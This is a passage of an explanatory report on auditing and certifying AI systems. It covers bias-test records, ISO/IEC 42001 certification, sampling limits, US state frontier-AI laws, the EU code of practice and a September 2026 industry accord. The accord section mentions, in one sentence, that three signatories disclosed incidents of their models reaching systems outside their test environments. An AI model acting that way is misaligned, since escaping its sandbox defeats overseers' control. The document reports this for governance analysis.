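- the version of the tool, the language model and its supplier, the instructions given to it, and all other settings;
- the full inputs and outputs of every run, with labels showing which runs were for debugging, tuning or the final result;
- the decision, with the name of the person who made it.

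Without the third item, nobody else can rerun the test. Suppliers sometimes serve the same language model in different forms, such as a compressed version that uses less computing power, and this can change its answers. Even identical settings don't guarantee identical output, so an outsider who finds 14 failures instead of 12 hasn't shown that the company lied. A result of 40 failures would be good reason to ask what changed.

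The company has to decide what to do about its 12 failures. Under the strict rule it can't claim a pass, but it could fix the tool, sell it only to employers who accept CVs in a single standard form, or collect more evidence. If the engineers fix the tool, they should test it again on new applications, because they have already studied the old failures. If the team collects more evidence, the plan should say how many extra tests it may run. Otherwise the team could add 50 tests at a time and stop as soon as the interval drops below 5%, which would be choosing its result.

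The plan should also cover what happens to customers in the meantime. A rule agreed in advance, such as warning every customer within a week of a failed test, might have helped the woman an employer turned down in April, after the March test found the gap between men and women.

### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, carried out most of this cycle on a real system and published the code. No outside body took part, so this was an internal evaluation, though they call it self-certification. The system came from RIOT, an art installation that reads a viewer's face through a webcam and changes the film according to the emotion it detects. They assessed the system with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions of trustworthiness.

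In an earlier attempt, the team found faults but couldn't fix them because nobody maintained the original software any more. For the new study, the team rebuilt the model, tested and improved it, and then assessed it again.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four emotions | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy by sex, ethnicity and age | Not possible at first, for lack of data | Measured |

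The most interesting finding is that the rebuilt model's confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% that each of the four emotions would get if confidence were spread evenly. The original model's documentation reported accuracy, which does not show this. Because the finding comes from a reconstruction, the original may have behaved a little differently.

The improvement is probably real but hard to measure exactly, because the team also changed the data between the two accuracy measurements. Higher confidence isn't always better. If 78.7% is the improved model's average confidence over all its answers, the model is now overconfident, since only 68% of its answers are right.

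Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded a minimum of 60%, and they judged the gaps between groups acceptable: about 3.6 percentage points between women and men, and just under 8 between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. But they give no reason for the 60% minimum or for the limit on acceptable gaps. They also passed the system on fairness even though its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.6%, more than 20 points lower than for everyone else. The team couldn't find more training data for that age group and pointed out that older people were not the installation's main audience. They reported the figure openly and said that other uses would require a fix.

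Whether the model passes depends heavily on who sets the limit and whether the limit applies to each group. It would have failed if the team had written down beforehand that every age group must reach 60%.

The assessment also covered only two of the six dimensions. The team didn't have time to assess others that it had rated as equally risky. A customer who heard only that the system had passed the Fraunhofer catalogue would be misled. Passing brings no legal benefit either, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and completing it doesn't replace the AI Act's own procedure.

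### What insiders can do better

The two attempts on the art installation offer a small natural comparison, because the same team used the same catalogue both times. In the first attempt, the team couldn't change the software and worked mainly from documents, and it produced a list of faults. In the second, it could change the software and had access to the model and its data, and it found and fixed a fault that the documents had hidden. Outside evaluators often have to work mainly from documents, on software they can't change.

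Insiders can also test the hiring tool before release, repeat the layout test every week, and run it again on the day the supplier updates the language model. An outside evaluator usually arrives later and sees only one version. A rough internal test that stops a bad release helps an applicant more than an excellent external test six months later.

Confidentiality causes part of the outsiders' disadvantage, which better software may reduce. In March 2026, NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software is meant to let evaluators run tests while developers and data owners keep control of their material. With such software, an outside team might test the tool on real CVs without receiving copies.

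Besides having different incentives, outsiders can test a system with questions its developer has never seen. In July, NIST started a programme that grades models on such blind data, initially for models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme won't help the buyer of a hiring tool yet, but a large employer can do something similar by asking for the developer's test plan and records, then rerunning the layout test on a thousand of its own old applications.

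## Certifying an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001

An employer that can't rerun the hiring company's tests may accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. To get one, the company has to let an outside certification body examine how it manages its AI work, for several days at first and then more briefly every year.

### The clauses and the controls

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard.

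| Clause | Subject | What the hiring company might show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | A list of the people its tool affects, and a statement of which products and offices are in scope |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy approved by top management, and named people with responsibilities |
| 6 | Planning | Its methods for assessing risks and effects on people, and its objectives |
| 7 | Support | Training records and a way of keeping documents up to date |
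| 8 | Operation | Finished risk and impact assessments, with evidence that staff acted on them |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitoring figures, an internal audit and a management review |
| 10 | Improvement | A record of what went wrong in March, why it happened and what has changed since |

ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security, has the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows it can reuse much of its existing work. SureCloud, which sells compliance software, estimates that such a company can be ready for certification in 90 days, compared with four to six months for one starting from nothing.

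According to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a specific measure, such as recording where training data came from or giving people a way to report harm. The objectives cover areas including AI policies, data, and relations with suppliers and customers.

The company chooses among the controls by starting from its own risks. It decides what to do about each risk, works out which controls that takes, and compares its list with Annex A in case it has forgotten something. It may also add controls of its own. The result goes into a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. Part of the hiring company's statement might look like this:

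| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | Included | The tool learns from employers' past choices, which may contain old prejudices |
| Let people report harm | Included | Applicants may notice a fault before employers do |
| Compare shortlisting rates by sex before each release (the company's own addition) | Included | The March test found a gap |
| Set rules for the company's own use of AI | Excluded | The company makes an AI tool but doesn't use AI itself |

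An auditor who notices the engineers writing code with a chatbot should challenge the last row. Auditors must check that the company has identified the controls required by its risk assessment, and that the assessment reflects what the company does, so they have some power to contest poorly justified exclusions. They are less likely to notice a risk that nobody at the company thought of, because no row in the table will mention it.

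### From application to certificate

Two standards govern the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. ISO/IEC 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). Most of the rules below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a free checklist from India's national accreditation body, NABCB, that reproduces much of both standards.

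The company first proposes a scope, which must include every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. The hiring company could therefore leave out an unrelated payroll product, but not the engineers who build the hiring tool. The language model it buys from another firm may be outside the scope, but the company must still consider it in the risk assessment.

The organisation may also want to keep source code or applicants' data from the auditors. The certification body then decides whether it can do a proper audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

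Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditor reads the policies, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and reports on whether the company is ready for stage 2. Sigman, of the American certification body Schellman, says this typically takes one or two days. The software vendor ISMS.online points out that the auditor will look for the results of the company's internal audit and management review, so both should already be finished. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, from the certification body LRQA, explains that LRQA's auditors grade any problems at this stage by severity, which gives the client a chance to fix them before the main visit.

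In stage 2, usually on site, auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. They have to judge whether the management system is effective and confirm that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Suppose they visit the hiring company in June and find that the gap in the March test exceeded the five points its policy allows, and that nobody warned employers. They can record a nonconformity, ISO's term for an unmet requirement. If the policy had allowed ten points, they might have had nothing to record about the gap itself, but they could still have asked how the company arrived at ten.

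A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Forgetting one warning could well be minor, while having no procedure for warning customers would probably be major. Auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then be checking their own advice at the next visit. The company therefore has to analyse the cause itself.

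The certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. If it can't do this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to review and accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known faults. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

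The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision and again the following year, then carry out a renewal audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits cover less than the first audit: they always include complaints, changes and earlier findings, but only a sample of the Annex A controls, according to Sigman. The certification body must suspend the certificate if the company refuses a visit or persistently falls short of the requirements. If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope.

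Anybody, including the woman turned down in April, can complain to a certification body about a certified client. The body has to consider whether the client's management system is working and pass a valid complaint on to the client, and it can send auditors at short notice. It can't give her an interview or compensation, and she may never see what the auditors found.

### The time an audit takes

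ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on calculating audit time. Certification bodies start from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, as the contents of the final draft show (ISO/IEC), and then adjust the result for other factors.

Suppose the hiring company has 40 such people. In a table that the audit firm Sensiba attributes to ISO/IEC 42006, the initial audit takes 8.5 auditor days if the company counts as an AI producer (responsible for a product's whole life cycle), 6 if it is a developer or provider, and 11.5 if it has several roles. An auditor day is one auditor's work for one day. The total includes writing the report but not following up on nonconformities, which takes extra time. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, surveillance takes about a third as long as the initial audit, which would be just under three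 auditor days a year for the AI producer.

This is probably enough time to read the main documents, talk to the important people and follow a few decisions through the records, but it leaves little time to rerun the company's tests.

The company supplies the headcount, and a lower count makes the audit cheaper. Contractors and supporting IT staff should be included, and a person who spends half her time on AI counts as half. In Sensiba's table, a producer with 25 people gets 7 auditor days and one with 26 gets 8.5, so auditors have good reason to check whether the company has left anyone out.

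### Ten systems out of 200

The hiring company has one main product, but a large bank might run 200 AI systems, from fraud detection to chatbots. Its auditors can't examine all of them, so they take a sample. Suppose that 10 of the 200 have a serious defect and the auditors pick 10 systems at random.

The chance that the first system they pick is sound is 190 in 200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are sound, and so on. The chance that all ten are sound is:

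190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × … × 181/191 ≈ 0.59

The auditors therefore have a 59% chance of seeing no defect at all, even if they would recognise every defect they came across. A larger sample helps, but slowly:

| Systems examined | Chance of seeing no defective system |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 30 | 19% |
| 51 | Just under 5% |

Fifty-one systems are a lot for an audit to cover. If 100 people at the bank work on AI and the bank has several roles, Sensiba's table gives 16 auditor days. Dividing all of that time among the 51 systems would allow about two and a half hours for each and leave none for interviews, reviewing policies or writing the report.

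The assumption that auditors recognise every defect is also optimistic, because they may look only at a system's paperwork. If they recognised a defect in only half of the faulty systems they examined, the chance of finding nothing in a sample of ten would rise from 59% to about 77%.

Auditors can do much better by focusing on the systems most likely to be defective. Suppose the bank has rated 40 of its systems as high-risk, and 8 of the 10 defective ones are among them. If the auditors draw their ten from those 40, the chance of seeing no defect drops to about 8%. This depends on the bank's ratings being sensible, so the auditors should spend some time checking them. They should probably also pick a few systems from the low-risk group, in case the bank has put a problematic one there.

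ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires every audit report to include a disclaimer that the auditors relied on a sample. The auditors must also tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty. The bank's customers normally see the certificate, not the report, so they may never see the warning.

### Who checks the auditors

A national accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. In the United States this is usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists both standards among its requirements. According to Sigman, the accreditation body reviews the certification body's procedures and its auditors' competence, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the process every year. Some certification bodies are accredited in several countries. BSI (2026), a British certification body, announced in March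 that it had American, British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. A team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information security audits can substitute during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. An auditor with one year of AI experience can ask for the hiring company's bias test, but may need more experience to notice that the engineers tuned the tool on their test data. A certification body can bring in a technical expert for such questions.

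The same rules are meant to keep auditors independent. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits under another name, or advertise that certification will be easier with a particular consultant. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body, and could look for a more lenient one next time.

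Some well-known certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI, about a year and a half before the standard came out. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how Canada's accreditation body ran a pilot and then used a draft of the standard to accredit its first certification body, MHM Advisory. Waiting for the final text would have left Canadian companies without an accredited certificate, but MHM Advisory had to switch to that text afterwards.

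### Certificates without accreditation

A firm can generally sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, and they may look much the same as accredited ones. But no accreditation body has checked whether the firm's auditors understand AI, how long they spent at the company they audited, or whether they wrote the policies they approved.

Sigman blames some of the confusion over accreditation on an organisation that claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft was out. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warns against cheap unaccredited offers. Both men work for accredited certification bodies and would gain if customers listened, but unaccredited firms do lack an outside check. They may still do careful work. A firm applying for accreditation has to carry out an audit while the accreditation body watches, so it needs a client before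 it is accredited.

A buyer can check in a few minutes whether the firm that issued a certificate is accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate should carry the accreditation body's mark, and that body can confirm whether the firm's accreditation covers the standard. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 alone isn't enough.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

This chain covers firms that certify management systems. It is much less developed for specialists who test an AI system for bias or try to make it fail. The UK government wants to expand that part of the market, which it calls third-party AI assurance, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for doing so in September 2025.

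The department planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance work. It treated certifying or registering individual professionals as a later step. It also wanted the group to work out what information companies need to give the assurance providers that assess them. Separately, it announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

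Starting with skills makes sense, since nobody can examine candidates fairly before agreeing on what they should know. But a careless tester can ignore a voluntary code. The work on information may be more useful, because even an excellent bias tester can't do much with data the company has picked.

### Reading a certificate

Automation Anywhere, a large American company that sells AI agents and automation software, has published the certificate it received from the certification body A-LIGN. The details in this table come from A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025).

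| Item | Entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The edition the auditors used |
| Certificate number | AIMS-AU-102125 | A customer can ask A-LIGN to confirm it |
| Original certification date | 21 October 2025 | The start of the first three-year cycle |
| Issue date | 21 October 2025 | The same day, so this isn't a renewal |
| Expiry date | 21 October 2028 | Valid until then only if the company keeps its certification in good standing |
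| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | The list of controls to ask for |

The certificate covers Automation Anywhere's management system within a defined scope. A-LIGN says it has not certified the company's products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to make clear that it doesn't authorise the certified company to label products. The company also can't put the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

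The scope of a certificate is the part to read most carefully, because companies often announce the certificate in the name of the whole firm. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Claude developer Anthropic (2025) and Microsoft have all published details of their certificates.

| Company | Products named | Certification body | Accreditation body | First certified or announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman | ANAB | November 2024 |
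| Anthropic | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Schellman | ANAB | January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind | International Accreditation Service | March 2025 |

AWS's original list of services in scope did not include Rekognition, which recognises faces and objects in images. The list may have grown since, and AWS refers customers to the certificate for the services it covers. Anthropic mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in a help article that covers only its commercial products, and deals with its consumer plans elsewhere, so the certificate may not cover the free version of Claude.

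A supplier's certificate doesn't cover its customers. If the hiring company ran its tool on Amazon Bedrock, it would still have to define its own scope, implement its own controls and undergo its own audit, as AWS tells customers.

Certification dates can also confuse readers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that an auditor "recertified" Copilot for the second consecutive year, with no nonconformities. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an audit one year after the first certificate would normally be a surveillance audit, which is narrower than a renewal. Microsoft may have asked for a full audit, but a customer would need to see the report or the new certificate to know which took place. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* is clearer because it gives a three-year period, from 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028, with a surveillance audit every year.

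A missing certificate is also easy to misread. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its products are covered by several security and privacy programmes, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the programmes it lists. This omission doesn't prove that OpenAI lacks the certificate, and it is poor evidence about how safe its models are.

### Whether a certified company's AI is safe

In announcing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic described it as "independent validation" of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. An audit against the standard can support that claim, which is narrower than the claim that an AI system is safe, as people sometimes take a certificate to mean. Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. The auditors would have looked for evidence that the company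 tests its systems and acts on the results, but a hurried reader could conclude that they had found the systems to behave as intended.

Critics object that such a certificate attests only to a process, not to a system's technical quality, a distinction that Autischer and colleagues also draw. The hiring company could pass the audit with a lax limit on the gap between men and women. The certificate also doesn't establish whether the company has obeyed the law, because the audit is not a legal compliance audit, as ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes. Unlike EN 18286, the certificate brings no presumption of conformity in the EU.

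Defenders reply that a process makes later checks possible. Suppose the rejected woman's lawyer asks for evidence the following April. A company with a working management system should be able to produce the March report, identify the version of the tool and name the person who let employers keep using it. A company without one might not know what its software did in April.

The critics are right about what a certificate proves, and an employer would be wrong to accept one in place of a bias test. The defenders still give a good reason to value the certificate, as long as somebody does the later check.

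Certification bodies could also combine the two kinds of check. Canada's pilot audited an organisation and reviewed individual AI products to see how the company's controls related to evidence about the products. Sartoretto reports the lesson that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general", and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as in forestry and food safety. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests (ISO/IEC, 2025).

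A scheme for hiring tools might specify the measure of bias, set a minimum number of test applications and have the auditors rerun the test on every product in scope. This might add a day or two to the audit of the hiring company, which has one product and already has its test data on file. It would hardly be practical for all 200 of the bank's systems, so the bank's auditors might rerun tests only on those that make decisions about people, such as the systems for loans and jobs.

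## Auditing frontier developers where standards are unsettled

The hiring company buys the language model inside its tool from another firm. If that firm is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, its auditors have a harder job than the hiring company's auditors do. They may have to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or break into computer systems it was not asked to access. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria, and few agreed standards contain criteria for questions like these.

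### Where the criteria could come from

An auditor could take criteria from the developer's own safety framework, a government code, or a general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

| Source | Who writes it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | It deals with the developer's own models and their dangerous abilities | The developer can set easy limits and change them later |
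| Government code | A public authority, or experts it appoints | It is the same for every company | It tends to be broad, and companies may be free not to sign |
| General standard | A standards body | Auditors already know how to check it | It covers management and has no test for dangerous abilities |

In a safety framework, a developer says publicly which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The wording determines how much an auditor can check. Suppose a developer fears that its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and considers three possible promises:

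| Promise | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| "We take biological risks seriously and test for them where appropriate." | Almost nothing |
| "Experts test every new model for biological risks before release." | Whether the tests took place, and who ran them |
| "We add safeguards before release if novices using the model score ten points higher on our test than novices using a search engine." | Whether the score passed the limit, and whether the safeguards were in place |

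Even with the third promise, the auditor can't tell whether ten points is a safe limit. The developer could keep that promise even if the limit is far too high. A public authority could set the limit instead, but it would need to know how test scores relate to the chance of a real attack, and researchers know little about that.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers. The main duties apply to "large" developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They do not cover harms such as discrimination against women by a hiring tool.

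| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required, "in detail" | Required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, one of which is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The section requires only an explanation, so a developer that had read ISO/IEC 42001 and found little of use in it could say so. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards"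 for the disclosures, and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Developers likewise only have to explain their approach to using outside evaluators, another of the ten subjects.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This bars a developer from reporting a test it never ran, but not from using a weak test that it describes honestly.

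New York nearly adopted a stricter law. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, because it required reasonable safeguards and told companies not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. An auditor could have applied the term "unreasonable", as courts do, though the first few cases would have been hard. Legislators then replaced that text. The framework provisions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follow California's list almost word for word, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

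Those two words may matter because a New York regulator could define them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California has given its Department of Technology a narrower task. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, considering "widely accepted national and international standards". Its advice will help decide which companies the law covers, but not how they should test a model.

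### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section on frameworks in Illinois's AI safety law. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, but a company that has only just become large enough to be covered gets 90 days before it applies. The section requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so most of the audit criteria come from what the developer has written. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls for compliance.

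The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, the phrase refers to rulebooks that accountants' bodies and a national oversight board maintain. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent. Nobody has written a generally accepted equivalent for frontier AI, and the Act's audit provisions don't assign anyone to write one.

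Several groups could end up doing it:

- The auditors themselves, if their habits from the first few audits become "best practices".
- The developers, by agreeing among themselves on what a good framework contains.
- A standards body such as SC 42, although its procedure takes years.
- The federal government. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the document has equivalent requirements on incident reporting and independent audits.

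The Act is more specific about who may carry out the audit. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and unlike in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, no accreditation body checks the auditor's competence.

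The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to review them at its offices and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense because an auditor's notes on an unreleased model would be valuable to a thief. They could also leave the auditor with little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding.

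The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied", a phrase that causes much the same trouble as in the Texas safe harbour. The report must also describe any material deviations, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The attorney general can then ask for access to the report, but the Act grants access "with redactions", so the state may not be entitled to the full text either. Elsewhere the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to have some, and a court may have to decide whether the state can demand them.

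A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, and New York has a similar rule. Penalties for breaking a framework give lawyers a reason to remove precise promises from it, because a vague promise, such as one to test "where appropriate", is hard to break. The audit may discourage this a little, because an auditor who finds nothing to check can say so in a partly public report.

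Employees could reveal some of what audits miss. An engineer who knows that colleagues ran a test twice and reported the better result can tell the state, while an auditor might never find this in the files. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who made the report, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

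### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

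Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test such a model, in addition to the developer's own tests. The code exempts a developer from this outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories are also supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards if one exists.

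The exception for when no qualified evaluator can be found is realistic, because few organisations can do this work. But it also gives developers less reason to search hard. A developer that wants to avoid outside evaluation could define "qualified" so narrowly that nobody applies, and there is no register of accredited evaluators to check its claim against.

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer may rely on the general-purpose AI code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The code has not gone through the public enquiry and citation in the Official Journal that a harmonised standard needs.

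If the Commission doubts that a developer's outside evaluator knew enough about biology, a developer that has followed the code can cite its compliance as evidence. The Commission will probably take that seriously because it published the code, but the developer still has to show that it met the Act's requirements.

This is likely to stay the case for years, because the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Meanwhile, the code may spread in other ways. Unlike SB 315, a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as having met its duty to write a safety protocol if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

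### The unpublished White House framework

The US government tests frontier models before release, under criteria that the public can't read. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for this within 60 days. According to The Next Web, a White House official said officials had met the deadline, but the framework's benchmarks for cyber abilities and its threshold for covering a model are classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will receive the details, and that the framework should set the rules for government access to a model up to 30 days before release. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework.

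Under the order, the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But Forlini also reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available. Developers may therefore hesitate to decline a test, even though it is voluntary.

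There are decent reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, and a list of what the government worries about might help an attacker. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because the government could publish how long testers get, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly without revealing the questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outside auditors also can't audit a company against criteria they aren't allowed to read. Much of the public's trust therefore has to rest on the government's testers, and critics already worry about CAISSI's independence from the White House.

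### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
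3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks use a similar arrangement, which is sensible because a problem has to get past several groups of people before it does harm. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

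News reports differ on what the auditor will examine. Mascellino reports that it will be whether the controls work. According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would mean testing the models. The difference matters because a developer could have excellent controls on paper and a model that gets around them. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

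According to Mascellino, the companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. Those meetings could matter more than the audits. All three state laws require developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus" best practices, and Illinois will have auditors check the resulting frameworks. If the six companies agree on what good practice is, they will have set many of the criteria for their own audits. ISO would at least have asked national bodies to vote, and CEN and CENELEC would have had to hold a public enquiry. But these companies employ many of the people who understand the models best, and a common practice they actually follow may be better than a formal standard that arrives in 2031.

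### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can differ widely in what the auditors got to see, and a short public summary may hide this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. It defines a frontier AI auditor as an outsider who verifies a developer's safety and security claims and compares its models and working methods with any standards that apply. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information" to do this.

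| Level | What the auditors can speak to | Access and trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | They rely heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | They see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
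| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | They take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived them in any way that matters | They need enough access to rule such deception out | Not yet feasible |

Auditors may need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff for interviews. How much access they need depends on the audit's scope and level.

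Suppose a developer claims that it tested whether its newest model could help someone make biological weapons and found the safeguards adequate. At AAL-1, auditors might read the developer's report and try the model themselves. At AAL-2, they might also read the raw test logs, interview the people who ran the tests and see the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. At AAL-3, they might examine the model's training and internals to check that the model the developer tested is the one it uses. At AAL-4, they would have to make sure that the developer wasn't running another, untested model somewhere else, perhaps by using records of its computing power that it couldn't alter. Inspectors of a treaty between rival countries would need something like this level of assurance, though a buyer of a hiring tool wouldn't.

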